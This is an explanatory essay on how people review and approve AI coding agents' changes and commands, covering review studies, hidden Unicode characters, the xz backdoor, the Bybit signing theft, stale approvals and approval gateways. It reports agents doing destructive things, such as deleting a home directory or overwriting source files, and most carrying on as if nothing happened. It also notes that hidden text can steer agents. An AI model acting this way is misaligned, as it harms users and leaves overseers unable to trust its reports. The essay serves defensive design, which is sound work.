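This result suggests that many reviewers know enough to recognise a flaw but aren't looking for one. Braz and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which developers missed a common vulnerability, but many found it when the researchers warned them it was there. They also cite a study of 40 students who wrote code to store passwords. None of the students who weren't asked for a secure solution stored the passwords securely, while 12 of those who were asked took at least some precautions.

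When a change touches something sensitive, giving one reviewer a specific task, such as "check who can now read customer records", is a better use of the finding than putting a security banner on every pull request. Participants saw the instruction only once, and it applied to a change that did have flaws. Reviewers would soon ignore a permanent banner, and it might prompt needless objections to sound changes.

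### The size of a change

Guides from the 2000s commonly recommended reviewing 200 to 400 lines at a sitting, at no more than about 500 lines an hour. These figures came largely from a study at Cisco by SmartBear, a company that sells review software. They are best treated as past advice, because the study counted the defects reviewers found per line of code, which doesn't show what share of the defects they missed.

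The file-order experiment suggests that reviewing slowly does not ensure that people find most defects. Participants had the first file, of about 45 lines, on screen for 8.6 minutes, or a little over 300 lines an hour. Their true pace was probably faster, since more than one file can be on screen at once. They found only 102 of the 212 defects they could have found (48%), in a change of roughly 250 lines.

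Reviewers pay less attention to each file in a larger change. Rahman and colleagues estimate that each additional file in a pull request lowers the odds that a given file will get a comment by 8.7%. Ten extra files would lower those odds by about 60%. A file with a 20% chance of a comment in a small pull request would have about a 9% chance if the pull request had ten more files.

The same study offers less support for the usual advice to keep changes as small as possible. In pull requests with two or three files, more than 60% of the files needed a later fix, compared with 35% in those with ten files and over 59% in those with 20 or more. The researchers think that very small changes may give reviewers too little context. They also warn against aiming for ten files. That warning is sound, because the figures depend on the same crude measure of bugs and the dip at ten may reflect the habits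 of particular projects.

The retention change is tiny, but its diff gives reviewers too little context. It would be easier to review if the pull request also included the code that reads the setting and a test of what gets deleted.

### How people review code that agents write

Coding agents have increased the amount of code to review much faster than companies have added reviewers. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer had set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer. By April 2026 the company had labelled about 90% of its pull requests as written by AI. The total number of pull requests had grown to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers had grown to only 1.5 times. The median change had also grown from 35 lines to 61.

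The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated reviews went the other way, from about 19% of pull requests to 84%. Applying these shares to the growth in volume shows roughly where the additional code went:

| | For every 100 pull requests before | Equivalent in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
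| A person reviewed it and commented | 39 | 65 |
| A person reviewed it without commenting | 50 | 146 |
| No person reviewed it | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

Reviewers kept doing careful work. They commented on more changes than before, about in line with the growth in the number of reviewers, but far more changes received no comments. An approval without comment may still be careful, because a sound change may not need one. Still, the typical reviewer's approvals without comment roughly doubled while their reviews with comments stayed at about three a month, as we would expect if reviewers had run out of time.

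People at this company did not pay less attention to code because AI wrote it. He and colleagues compared changes by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size, and found that those with the AI label were just as likely to get a human review. They also received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to go from first review to merge.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers the open-source repositories of 224 organisations that work on AI. The share of pull requests with a human review was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for AI-written ones than for the rest. The comparison doesn't adjust for who wrote the change, so part of the gap may come from developers whose work gets little review anyway. Comments per thousand lines fell for every kind of pull request.

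Many reviewers now also use AI to read the code. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% of developers reported using it to understand pull requests or guide their review, and 25% reported using it to decide which changes to focus on. This can save time, but a reviewer who reads a summary instead of the code relies on the summary to mention any important change.

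Security-related changes should be where human review is at its most careful. Rabbi, Turzo and colleagues (2026), in *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests*, examined 675 such changes by coding agents. They ran Semgrep, a program that searches code for known patterns of weakness, on each project before and after the change. In 104 cases the change introduced at least one new alert. The published percentages imply these counts for the 573 changes that people had merged or closed:

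| | New alert | No new alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected | 29 | 190 | 219 |
| Merged | 51 | 303 | 354 |
| Total | 80 | 493 | 573 |

Projects rejected 36% of the changes with a new alert and 39% of those without one, so their decisions were almost unrelated to the alerts. The projects did not necessarily merge 51 vulnerabilities, because such programs raise false alarms and reviewers may have rightly dismissed some alerts. More than a third of all alerts concerned inefficient text-matching patterns, which are often harmless. But a rejection is poor evidence that anyone found a security problem, because the projects often rejected changes for reasons such as inactivity or missing tests.

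*Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (Siddiq, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used a broader filter on the same collection and found 1,293 security-related changes. Projects merged these less often than other agent-written changes and took longer to decide, which the researchers interpret as greater scrutiny. Part of that time may be waiting, since a pull request can sit unread for a week. Rejection was also more closely associated with complexity and wordiness than with security topics. Reviewers may be sensibly rejecting changes that are hard to check, but this would let through a dangerous change that is short and tidy.

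### What a steady revert rate can show

At the company with the doubling target, reverts (changes that undo earlier ones) made up a slightly smaller share of pull requests after the surge in AI-written code than before it. Developers were also no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the weeks after an AI-written change. From these results, He and colleagues conclude only that quality did not drop suddenly, which is a weaker claim than that reviewers were as careful as ever.

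A merged defect leads to a revert only if someone notices it, traces it to the change and decides to undo the change instead of repairing it. If *p* and *d* again stand for prevalence and detection rate, and *u* is the share of merged defects that someone later reverts, then the number of reverts per proposed change is

*p* × (1 − *d*) × *u*

The revert rate can stay the same even when reviewers stop far fewer defects. Suppose 5% of changes have a defect, reviewers stop 40% of those, and people revert a third of the defective changes that get merged. That gives one revert per 100 changes. If reviewers stop only 10%, the rate is still one in 100 if people revert 22% of the merged defects, perhaps because they are too busy to trace them. It is also one in 100 if people still revert a third, but the agents have improved and only 3.3% of changes have a defect.

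The approved retention change could go unnoticed for months, and nobody would revert it until someone needed a ten-day-old backup. Changing the setting back to 30 would not recover that backup. To find out how carefully people review, an organisation therefore needs to test reviewers with some changes it knows are bad.

### A reading order, and when to refuse

*Not One to Rule Them All* (Bouraffa, Brandt and colleagues, 2025) found that reviewers departed from the default alphabetical order when commenting on files in 44.6% of 23,241 pull requests. Some started with the largest change, others with the tests or with the files closest to the pull request's description. Reviewers who departed from the default order also commented on a larger share of the files, but they may be more thorough anyway.

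No single order has strong evidence behind it. Putting the largest changes first was slightly better than alphabetical order at bringing the files that reviewers commented on to the top in the IntelliJ data. According to Bouraffa and colleagues, an experiment with 93 developers found that those who read the tests first caught more defects in the tests and just as many in the rest of the code. The following order combines these results with the retention example, and nobody has tested it as a whole:

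1. Read the original request, before the agent's description of its work, and note what should change.
2. Go through the list of files and question any that the request doesn't explain.
3. Start with the file that could do the most harm, which is often a short one that controls settings, permissions, payments or deletion.
4. Find the callers of each changed value or function in that file, and ask for a dry run if the change could destroy something.
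5. Read the tests, and look especially for any that the change removes or weakens.
6. Read the other files from the bottom of the list upwards, so that the last file isn't always the one that gets the least attention.
7. Go back over the change once for a single named danger, such as leaked passwords.
8. Approve only the version on the screen, since the author may push more code afterwards.

A reviewer should refuse a change as too large to check if they can't read all of it in the time they have. Someone with half an hour who reads 300 lines an hour can check about 150 lines. Lines that a program can verify don't count towards that limit. For example, if an agent has renamed a function in 400 files, the reviewer can run the same renaming command and confirm that the result is identical.

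A change is also too large to check when it could do something irreversible and the reviewer can't name the evidence that it won't, or that someone wants it to. This applies to a diff of any length. The retention change has only two marked lines, but it is too large to check without the callers and a dry run.

A reviewer who refuses a change should ask for specific evidence or for smaller pull requests that each make sense alone. Putting a setting in one pull request and the code that reads it in another would be unhelpful. Asking a colleague to divide up a week's work used to be awkward and time-consuming, but an agent can often do it in minutes. The reviewer can then diff the combined result against the original proposal, and that diff should be empty.

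## What the approval view leaves out

A good reading order helps only with what is on the screen. Someone who reads every word, with the agent's earlier steps beside the request, can still miss content that the page collapses, characters that the viewer doesn't render, or the contents of a file that isn't readable text. The action's effect may also depend on an outside package, code that a short command calls, or the state of the system.

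*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* gives a rough idea of how often approvers lack the information they need. The researchers counted the user's review as a cause in 105 of their 290 reports, which date from February 2024 to March 2026. These include the 80 cases of automatic approval and the 31 of uninformative prompts mentioned earlier. Since those add up to 111, six reports presumably involve both, which leaves about 25 in which an uninformative prompt was the only problem with the review.

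This is under a tenth of the reports, but public reports miss any damage that nobody noticed. The researchers also argue that uninformative prompts are one reason people turn on automatic approval. If so, some of the 80 belong here too. Filters that judge commands by their wording read the same text and have the same trouble, and they contributed to the problem in 52 reports. Users can't rely on the agent to tell them afterwards either. Where a report described the agent's reaction, 68% of agents carried on as if nothing had gone wrong.

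### Content folded away or too large to display

Suppose an agent gathers a shop's customer messages into one file of 9,000 lines and also changes the refund period from 30 days to 14. Review sites often hide the contents of a file that large, so the reviewer sees only its name and a button that loads it. Loading the file would show the new refund period, but nothing on the page gives the reviewer a reason to load it. The simplest remedy is to run `git diff --stat` on a local copy to list every changed file with its number of changed lines, and then open whatever the page didn't show.

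Large changes are also awkward to search. GitHub virtualizes only the largest pull requests, according to its *Improved pull request files changed February 5 updates* (2026). A virtualized page normally loads only the part near the visible area, so the browser's own search may miss the rest. A reviewer who searches such a page for "refund" and finds nothing should repeat the search on a local copy.

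Sometimes the page shows all the text but doesn't help the reviewer find the change. Müller (2023), in *Unicode tricks in pull requests*, tested how GitHub, GitLab and Bitbucket displayed a small edit inside a block of code that had also moved. None of them highlighted the edit. When the code stayed in place but its line breaks changed, only Bitbucket highlighted the edit, because it can compare words as well as lines. Müller's company sells a competing diff tool, but he published the test files, so anyone can repeat the comparison. Git's `--color-moved` option helps by colouring moved lines differently from new ones.

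### Characters and encodings that the viewer does not render

Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, includes some characters with no visible shape and others that control whether text runs left or right. These characters have legitimate uses, such as mixing Arabic and English on one line, but they also turn up by accident. A developer who copies the name of a setting from a chat window may copy an invisible character with it, and the program will ignore the setting because the name doesn't match.

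Since 2021, GitHub's *Warning about bidirectional Unicode text* has appeared on files whose text may run in a different order from the one on screen. In May 2025, GitHub added a warning for hidden text, noting that AI in particular may interpret such text differently from how it appears. An agent could therefore follow instructions that its user can't see. GitHub tells reviewers to open the file in an editor that shows hidden characters, such as Visual Studio Code, and check that each one is necessary.

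When Müller tested the three sites in December 2023, all three warned about reversed text, but none warned about invisible or look-alike characters. GitHub's later warning covers at least some invisible characters. Look-alikes are harder to flag because each is an ordinary letter in some alphabet. heise online's *New attack scam on GitHub and Co* describes a demonstration by Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the download tool curl. It used a web address containing a letter from the wrong alphabet. GitHub marked the line as changed, but the old and new addresses looked the same. Müller's remedy is a program that scans every pull request for such characters and blocks the merge if it finds any, though translation files would need an exception.

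Encodings, the rules that turn stored bytes into characters, cause a similar problem. An older Windows encoding stores £ as the single byte A3, while UTF-8, the usual encoding today, stores it as the two bytes C2 and A3. If an agent converts a price list to UTF-8 and the till software still reads it in the old encoding, "£1" will print as "Â£1".

Microsoft's *How various git diff viewers represent file encoding changes in pull requests* (2024) compared four tools on a file that contained a pound sign. It also tested a byte order mark, an invisible marker at the start of a file that some programs use to identify the encoding.

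| | File converted to UTF-8 | Byte order mark added |
|---|---|---|
| Git command line | Shows the old byte and the new £ | Shows an extra space |
| GitHub | Shows a placeholder for the old character and the new £ | Marks the line as changed, with no visible difference |
| Azure DevOps | "The file differs only in whitespace", but shows no change | Same message, and no change |
| Visual Studio | Lists the file as modified, with "0 changes" | Same |

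If the same commit had also reworded a sentence, Azure DevOps would have highlighted the changed words but not shown the new encoding. A reader replied that the site sometimes lists both encodings above the file. These results are almost two years old and Müller's are nearly three, so a team should check its own tools. A harmless pull request with a converted file, an invisible character and a look-alike character takes a few minutes to prepare. The lasting remedy is to require one encoding for all text files and have a program reject anything else.

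### Generated and binary files

Suppose an agent fixes a bug in a website's source code and also submits the compressed version that browsers download. The compressed file is a single line of 200,000 characters, which nobody will read. If the agent built it from the wrong copy of the source, customers will still have the bug after a reviewer approves the fix.

The remedy is to leave generated files out of the pull request and have a build server make them from the reviewed source. If a generated file has to be included, the server can build its own copy and compare the two byte for byte. The comparison works only if the build gives the same result every time, and many builds don't, for example because they insert the date.

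For images, spreadsheets and compiled programs, Git normally shows only that the two versions differ. A program can often convert a spreadsheet to text so that Git can show what changed. If a compiled program's source isn't available, the practical option is to run the program somewhere safe and watch what it does.

### Outside packages

An upgrade to a library that produces invoices may change just one line in a settings file, from `"invoice-pdf": "4.1.2"` to `"invoice-pdf": "4.2.0"`. That edit may bring in thousands of changed lines of code from the library and the other packages it uses. A diligent reviewer could compare the two versions in the library's repository, but the package that the agent installs may not match the repository.

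That happened with xz, a compression tool that many Linux systems include. In *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, Freund (2024) described how he noticed logins using too much processor time and traced the cause to malicious code in xz. Part of that code existed only in the packages the project distributed.

Lasse Collin, the project's longtime developer, published his own account, *XZ backdoor*, under his online name (Larhzu, 2024). He writes that the repository contained malicious files, but they were harmless without the trigger code, which was never in the repository. The packages for versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1 contained the working backdoor. Someone who had read every line of the repository would still have missed the trigger code. Checking the signature wouldn't have helped, because the co-maintainer who built the packages had also signed them.

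A difference between the release package and the repository was not suspicious in itself. Fedele explains in *XZ Utils Backdoor* that Linux distributions normally use the release package because it includes generated files that the repository leaves out, and that most projects never formally compare the two. Collin reviewed the earlier changes, published his notes and released a clean version, 5.6.2, on 29 May 2024. Larabel (2024) reports in *XZ 5.6.2 Released With The Frightening Backdoor Removed* that Sam James joined him as a supporting maintainer.

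Someone approving an upgrade can build the package from the reviewed repository, or compare the package with the repository and ask for an explanation of every file that differs. This is too much work for one reviewer on one pull request, but a company could do it once for each new version and let its agents install only approved versions.

### Code behind a short command

Approving `python3 setup.py` authorises whatever the script contains. The script may load other files, start other programs or contact a server, with the user's access rights. The prompt shows the names of a language and a file, which stay the same when somebody rewrites the file. The command is probably about as common among bad requests as among good ones, so reading it barely helps the user judge whether the request is bad.

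An approval prompt for `cargo build`, an everyday command that compiles a project written in the Rust language, would show only the command itself. The command also runs scripts that come with the packages the project uses. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* gives the example of a malicious package whose script reads the key the user needs to log in to servers and then alters their shell settings.

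The command on the screen may not be exactly what runs, because the shell rewrites parts of it first. In one of the 290 reports, an agent tried to delete a file named "~" and deleted the user's home directory, because the shell expands "~" to that directory's path. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) lists other commands that run more than they show, including ones that insert another command's output. For example, `rm -r $(cat old-folders.txt)` deletes every folder named in a file that the approver hasn't seen.

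Under the paper's rule, a harness may run a command without asking only if it can interpret every character exactly as the shell will. The researchers admit that their own harness doesn't yet meet this standard. The rule prevents the harness from automatically running commands it can't reliably interpret, but it also sends the least readable commands to people, who see the same text. The prompt should therefore show the command after the shell's substitutions, with the actual folder names, whenever the harness can work them out safely.

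When a command runs a script, the approval prompt should show the script and mark what has changed since the user last approved it. In Claude Code, pressing Ctrl+E on a supported prompt shows an explanation of the command and its risk without running it, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*. This helps with unfamiliar syntax, but an explanation based only on the command can't show what the script contains.

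### The state of the system

The database command `DELETE FROM orders WHERE status = 'draft'` might remove 12 rows from a test database, but 40,000 from the live one, where the sales team keeps unfinished orders as drafts. Which database the command reaches may depend on a setting that the approval prompt doesn't show.

The approver can find out how many rows the deletion would remove by running a read-only query with the same condition, `SELECT count(*) FROM orders WHERE status = 'draft'`. It would be better if the harness ran the query and showed the result in the prompt, next to the database name and the account in use. The number can still change before the deletion starts, so the approval also needs to be tied to the count shown.

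### When the screen shows a different action

All of these views are incomplete but true, whereas the one that signers at the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit saw in February 2025 was false. Bybit (2025) announced that it had been making a routine transfer from a cold wallet, which stays offline, to a wallet for everyday use. Several people had to sign the transaction. The page showed them the transfer they expected, but the transaction they signed gave an attacker control of the cold wallet. The FBI attributed the theft to North Korea in *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025).

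Reading the page more carefully would not have helped. CertiK's *Bybit Incident Technical Analysis* reports that Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, signed last and said all the signers had seen the correct address. They had a second display on a hardware wallet, a small device that holds the signing key, but Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* reports that they didn't verify the full details there.

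It would be harsh to blame this on carelessness. Trail of Bits' *Implement EIP-7730 today* (2025) argues that most users would have found the true details nearly impossible to interpret, and that checking a transaction rigorously across several devices takes several minutes. *Enforceable Human-Readable Transactions* includes a picture of a hardware wallet prompting its user to verify the 54th field of a transaction, with more fields to follow.

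A week after the theft, the team behind the wallet software promised to lead an effort to make transactions easier to verify (Safe Ecosystem Foundation, 2025). The remedy that has since emerged is for the signing device to translate the transaction. In raw form, half an ether appears as 500000000000000000 because the software counts in units of 10⁻¹⁸ ether. With a description file for that type of transaction, the device can show "Swap 0.5 ETH for minimum 800 USDC" instead.

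*Clear Signing* (Bruikman, 2026) announced an open standard for these descriptions in May 2026. Anyone can submit a description (Unchained, *Ethereum Foundation Launches Clear Signing Standard to End Blind Signing Exploits*), and independent reviewers vouch for its accuracy. Each wallet then decides which sources to trust. The signer now depends on those reviewers, and a device without a description of a transaction can still show only technical data. In that case, the device should probably refuse to sign for large sums.

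The same idea would work for an agent's most dangerous actions. If the program that proposes a payment also draws the approval screen, one fault can corrupt both. A separate device that the program can't alter would let the approver compare the decoded payment with what the approval screen shows.

### Dry runs and isolated trials

A dry run is quick, but it relies on whoever wrote the program to make the report accurate. A script can report one thing and do another, by mistake or on purpose. An isolated trial actually runs the action on a copy and records what changes, as Caper does before its automated reviewer decides.

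In one case Wu and colleagues describe, a user asked an agent to deploy a project by running a compiled program. The program deployed the project but also replaced a source file with a one-word comment. Auto mode let it run. Caper's trial report showed the replaced line, so its reviewer blocked the command and the agent copied the files itself. In another case, a command to update a database also deleted three tables, and the report showed the file shrinking from 32 KB to 20 KB. The reviewer could see something was wrong without reading the compiled program or opening the database.

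The researchers also varied what the reviewing model received, using the 102 tasks with a harmful tool and their safe twins:

| What the model received | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| Conversation and predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| Conversation and observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |
| Conversation and observed effects, without the changed lines | 13.7% | 2.9% |
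| Command and observed effects, without the conversation | 1.0% | 0% |

A model predicted the effects by reading the command and the files it referred to. This prevented about as much harm as watching the command run (four harmful tasks with prediction and eight with a trial run, a difference that could be chance), but the reviewer remained suspicious of most of the safe twins. A trial run is most useful for showing that a command is harmless. Leaving out the changed lines raised the number of harmful tasks from eight to 14, so a report that only names the changed files is probably not enough. Nobody had asked for the damage in these tasks, so the reviewer could recognise it without knowing the user's request. The last row therefore doesn't show that the request is irrelevant.

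Good evidence does not make up for a poor reviewer. When the researchers used a weaker model as the reviewer, the trial report cut wrong blocks from 53.9% to 4.9%, but harm rose from 25.5% to 33.3%. They did not test people, so how well people would judge from the report is unknown. On their larger set of tasks, the typical report was under one kilobyte, which a person could read in about a minute.

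A trial also covers only one run. A program that does harm only at the end of the month will look harmless in a trial on the tenth. Nobody can take back an email or a change to somebody else's server, so in a trial those actions need a stand-in that records the request and sends a dummy reply. The copy used for the trial should contain no real passwords, or the system should require approval before a program reads them.

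*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* takes the last approach. Its file system, YoloFS, asks the user before a program reads something sensitive and holds all changes to files until the user has reviewed them. In eight of 11 tasks with hidden side effects, agents noticed and reversed the damage. In the other three, the changes looked to the agent like part of the task, so the user would have had to catch them in the final review.

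### A checklist for missing information

The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* advises that before approving a command, users ask exactly what it touches, whether it relies on a broad wildcard, whether it is reversible, whether it could print a password, and whether a read-only command would do instead. The approval prompt often doesn't include enough information to answer these questions. The following checklist sorts these and other questions by where the answer can come from.

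What the approver can look up:

- the account, machine and database that the command will use
- the files or rows that a pattern matches, with a read-only search
- whether a backup exists, and whether anyone has restored from it
- the contents of a script, if it is short and calls nothing else
- the differences between two versions of a package, in its repository

What the tool must reveal:

- every file in the change, including folded ones, with the number of changed lines
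- anything the view has shortened or could not read
- invisible and look-alike characters, and changes of encoding
- whether a generated file matches a fresh build from the reviewed source
- whether a package matches its repository
- for a large payment, the decoded transaction on a separate device

What only an isolated run can show:

- which files a build, installer or long chain of scripts changes, and how
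- what a compiled program does when its source isn't available
- whether a program tries to read passwords or contact an outside server
- how much data a database update removes, tried on a recent copy

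## Making sure that what runs is what was approved

Even a complete and accurate approval view shows the action only as it stood when someone read it. The software acts seconds or even days later. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use gap, in which a fact changes after a program checks it but before the program relies on it. In an approval step, a person does the checking, so the gap can be long.

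The action itself can change between approval and execution, for instance because the agent revises its plan. The state of the world can also change, so that an action that was harmless when approved does damage when it runs. The approver's authority can change too, if they move to another job or lose their access. A standing rule is in effect an approval with no end date, so it can stay in force for months while any of these change.

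### An approval that is an hour old

Suppose an agent proposes a Terraform plan that deletes a database server called `reports-2`, which looks unused.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:00 | An engineer confirms that nothing uses `reports-2` and approves the plan. |
| 10:20 | The invoicing team, which needs space, starts storing invoices on `reports-2`. |
| 11:00 | The deployment program runs the plan and deletes the server, with 40 minutes of invoices on it. |

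The engineer checked the right thing and got the right answer. The plan that ran at 11:00 matched the one they had approved character for character, but the fact that made it acceptable had changed.

A deployment program can guard against most such changes by running an action only if all four of these conditions hold:

1. The digest of the action matches the digest of the approved action.
2. The relevant state has the same version as it had at the time of approval.
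3. The approval has not expired.
4. Nothing has used the approval before.

A digest is a short fingerprint that a program calculates from the content of a file or message. With SHA-256, a common method, the fingerprint is 256 bits long whether the input is one line or a million, and changing a single character produces a very different fingerprint. Nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same SHA-256 fingerprint.

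The digest protects only what goes into it. If it covers only the text `python3 setup.py`, it will still match after somebody rewrites the script, so it should also cover the script's contents. If the same action is written in two different ways, the digests will differ and the program will refuse an action that was approved. Kodathala and colleagues therefore convert each action to a standard form before computing the digest, with full file paths, lower-case email addresses and settings in a fixed order.

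A state version is a number or label that changes whenever the state does. Allowing each approval to be used only once matters most for payments. If the connection fails after a bank has sent a refund but before the agent receives confirmation, the agent may well request the refund again, and the second request will look exactly like the one the person approved.

| Change between 10:00 and 11:00 | Which condition stops the run? |
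|---|---|
| The agent adds a second server to the plan | Digest |
| The invoicing team's change updates the record that the program checks | State version |
| The invoicing team's change doesn't touch that record | None |
| The run slips to the next day | Expiry |
| A fault starts the same job twice | Single use |
| The engineer loses the right to approve production changes | None |
| The company decides to keep the server, but nobody cancels the approval | None |

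Expiry limits how long the last two problems can go unnoticed, but it doesn't detect them. A program can detect lost authority by checking the approver's rights again just before it acts. If the approver no longer has those rights, it is less clear whether the program should refuse. The approver may have made a sound decision at 10:00 and then moved to another team, or someone may have stolen the account at 9:55 and given the approval themselves. The program usually can't tell which happened, so it should ask someone else before taking an irreversible action.

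The checks also have to happen in the same step as the action, or the data could change in the moment between them. Databases make this fairly easy with transactions, which are groups of changes that take effect together or not at all. In the earlier example of deleting draft orders, the program could start a transaction, delete the rows and compare the number deleted with the number the approver saw. If the approver saw 12 and the database deleted 15, the program cancels the transaction and the rows remain. The counts can match by coincidence if one draft has gone and another has appeared, so comparing a digest of the order numbers is safer.

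### How delay raises the risk

The chance that an approval goes stale depends on how often relevant changes happen and how long the approval waits. Suppose changes arrive at random at an average rate of *λ* an hour, and the approval waits *t* hours. Divide the wait into *n* short slices. Each slice has a chance of about *λt*/*n* of containing a change, so the chance that none of them does is

(1 − *λt*/*n*)ⁿ

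As the slices get shorter, this approaches exp(−*λt*). The chance of a stale approval is therefore

1 − exp(−*λt*)

The following figures are an illustration with an invented rate of 0.5 relevant changes an hour, or one every two hours.

| Wait | Chance that the approval is stale |
|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 8% |
| 1 hour | 39% |
| 2 hours | 63% |
| 8 hours | 98% |

At this rate, approvals would have to expire after about six minutes to keep the risk below 5%. This is clumsy, because 95% of the approvals that reached the limit would still have been good. A version check cancels an approval only when something has changed. Expiry works better as a backup for changes that no version number records.

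The formula assumes that changes are independent and equally likely at any hour. Real changes tend to bunch together, for example before a release. Bunching leaves more quiet hours, so an approval given at a random time would be safer than the table shows. But people approve deployments when everyone is busy deploying, which is when the rate of changes is highest.

A stale approval can still be correct. If only one relevant change in five would have led the engineer to refuse, harmful changes occur at a rate of 0.1 an hour, and the chance of at least one during an hour's wait is about 10% instead of 39%.

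Field data on the time between approval and run would show which part of this table matters. HashiCorp's and GitHub's guides to their approval features give no figures for how long approvals wait. In a question to the European Banking Authority, the European Banking Federation, an industry association, said that the final amount of a card payment is often settled hours or days after the customer approves, and in a few cases weeks. The federation was arguing for more leeway and offered no measurements. An organisation can easily find its own figures, since most deployment logs record both the approval and the run.

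### How existing systems narrow the gap

Several systems in everyday use enforce part of the four-condition rule. They differ mainly in what they hold constant.

| | What has to stay the same | What can still change unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| Saved Terraform plan | The listed changes and Terraform's record of the infrastructure | Anything outside that record |
| GitHub's dismissal of stale approvals | The diff and the point where the branch split off | Code elsewhere that the change relies on |
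| Merge queue | Nothing, but tests must pass on the combined code | Anything the tests don't cover |
| European payment code | The amount and the payee | The reason for the payment |

#### Saved infrastructure plans

HashiCorp's *Create a Terraform plan* says that a saved plan contains the list of changes, a copy of the configuration, the versions of the plugins that will make the changes, and Terraform's record of the infrastructure at the time. An answer in the forum thread *Question on "Error: Saved plan is stale"* describes how Terraform checks whether that record is still current. Terraform stores its record as a series of snapshots, with a label for the series and a counter that rises with each new snapshot. The plan file holds the label and the counter, and Terraform applies the plan only if both exactly match the latest snapshot.

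In the `reports-2` example, this check would have stopped the deletion if the invoicing team had set up its database through the same Terraform record. If the team had just logged in and created some tables, the counter would not have changed, so the check would not have stopped the deletion. HashiCorp's *Apply Terraform configuration* notes that a change made after the plan can cause an error if it prevents Terraform from carrying out the plan as written, for example if somebody deletes a storage folder by hand. But Terraform can still delete a server after another team has started using it, so that change would not cause this error.

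A team can also approve one plan and run another. HashiCorp's *Running Terraform in automation* recommends keeping only one plan waiting at a time, because applying it changes the record and invalidates every other plan based on that record. The guide also warns that Terraform can't check whether the login that made the plan reaches the same resources as the login that applies it. A company might sensibly create plans with a read-only login, but if the two logins belong to different accounts, the engineer has reviewed the wrong infrastructure.

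HashiCorp's hosted service also offers speculative plans, which are previews that nobody can apply. The actual run makes a new plan, which may include changes that no one has reviewed if the configuration has changed since the preview. HashiCorp advises approving runs promptly and preventing anyone from changing the infrastructure by another route.

#### Code approvals and merge queues

A repository can be set to dismiss stale approvals. According to GitHub's *About protected branches*, GitHub then records the state of the diff when a reviewer approves it. If the diff later changes because the author pushes new code or someone merges a related change, GitHub dismisses the approval. It also dismisses the approval if new changes appear at the merge base, the last commit shared by the branch and the main code.

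GitHub's *Security enhancements to required approvals on pull requests* (2023) introduced the merge-base rule and two others. An approval now counts only towards the pull request in which the reviewer gave it. GitHub also rejects a merge made on a developer's own machine unless it is identical to the one the site would have made.

For large pull requests with many reviewers, GitHub offers a milder option that keeps old approvals valid but requires someone other than the person who made the latest push to approve it. GitHub calls this a compromise and says dismissing old approvals is safer for teams worried about unapproved content. By default, administrators can bypass all of these rules, so a team that relies on them should turn on the setting that applies them to everyone.

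Even the strict version compares only a limited part of the code. Suppose one pull request adds a call to a function named `send_invoice`, and a colleague merges another that renames the function. The first pull request's diff and the point where its branch split off haven't changed, so its approval stands, but the program breaks once both changes are in the main code.

A merge queue can catch this. According to GitHub's *Managing a merge queue*, GitHub combines each approved change with the latest main code and the changes ahead of it in the queue, runs the required tests on the result, and merges the changes if the tests pass. The reviewer doesn't have to approve the change again, which is reasonable when the question is whether the code still works. A merge queue would not help with the backup setting in the earlier example, because tests can't show whether the company still wants to keep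 backups for 30 days.

#### Payments

The European payment code described earlier identifies the approved action well, because it is tied to the amount and the payee. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) calls this dynamic linking. The bank may accept the code only once and must prevent tampering with what the payer sees, from the first screen until the code is used. Without that protection, a payer could give a valid code for a payment they had never seen.

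The rule is looser for a batch of payments, where the code has to match only the total and the list of payees. On that wording, the code would still be valid if two suppliers' amounts were swapped, so a company that approves batches should probably check each amount as well. The code also remains valid if circumstances change, for example if a supplier cancels an order an hour after the buyer approves the payment. The EU plans to replace the directive behind this regulation, but The Paypers' *PSD3 and PSR clear ECON, fraud rules due from late 2028* (2026) reports that most of the new provisions would not apply until late 2028 or 2029.

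### One record for the display and the execution

Kodathala and colleagues borrow from these payment rules to define when an approval protects an agent's action. Someone who controls the agent must not be able to produce the approval, and the approval must commit to exactly the action that executes. An agent that asks "Shall I continue?" in its own chat window fails the first condition, because the answer arrives through a channel the agent can write to. Moving the question to the user's phone solves that problem, but if the agent still writes the text shown there, the user is approving the agent's description, which may not match the action that executes.

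This is why the researchers want the display to come from the action itself. If the display is wrong, then even with a perfect binding the system will execute something the approver never agreed to, as happened to the signers at Bybit. The approver is protected only if the display, the digest and the execution all come from the same record.

The ASU system puts a separate program, a gateway, between the agent and the tools. The agent sends the gateway a proposed action, which the gateway stores in standard form. The gateway then produces the approval view from the stored copy and sends it to the user's phone. If the user approves, the phone signs the digest. The gateway marks the approval as used and executes the stored copy, so any changes the agent has since made to its own version have no effect. The gateway's own work takes a few thousandths of a second.

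The researchers checked the design with Tamarin, a program that searches for ways to break a security protocol. It proved that each approval leads to at most one execution. It also proved that an action runs under an approval only if the user approved that action. This second proof relies on three assumptions: the user decides from the generated display and not from the agent's explanation, nobody else can register a phone in the user's name, and the page on the phone shows the action that the phone signs. The proof failed when the researchers removed any one of these. The assumption about the user is the hardest to guarantee because it depends on how people read.

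In 27,108 scripted trials, changes made to an action after approval always went through when the approval wasn't tied to the action, and never did with the full system. The researchers expected this, since later changes can't affect a program that executes only a stored copy. They also audited existing products and found that the action could change after approval in four of the eight agent runtimes where they could measure how approval was tied to execution.

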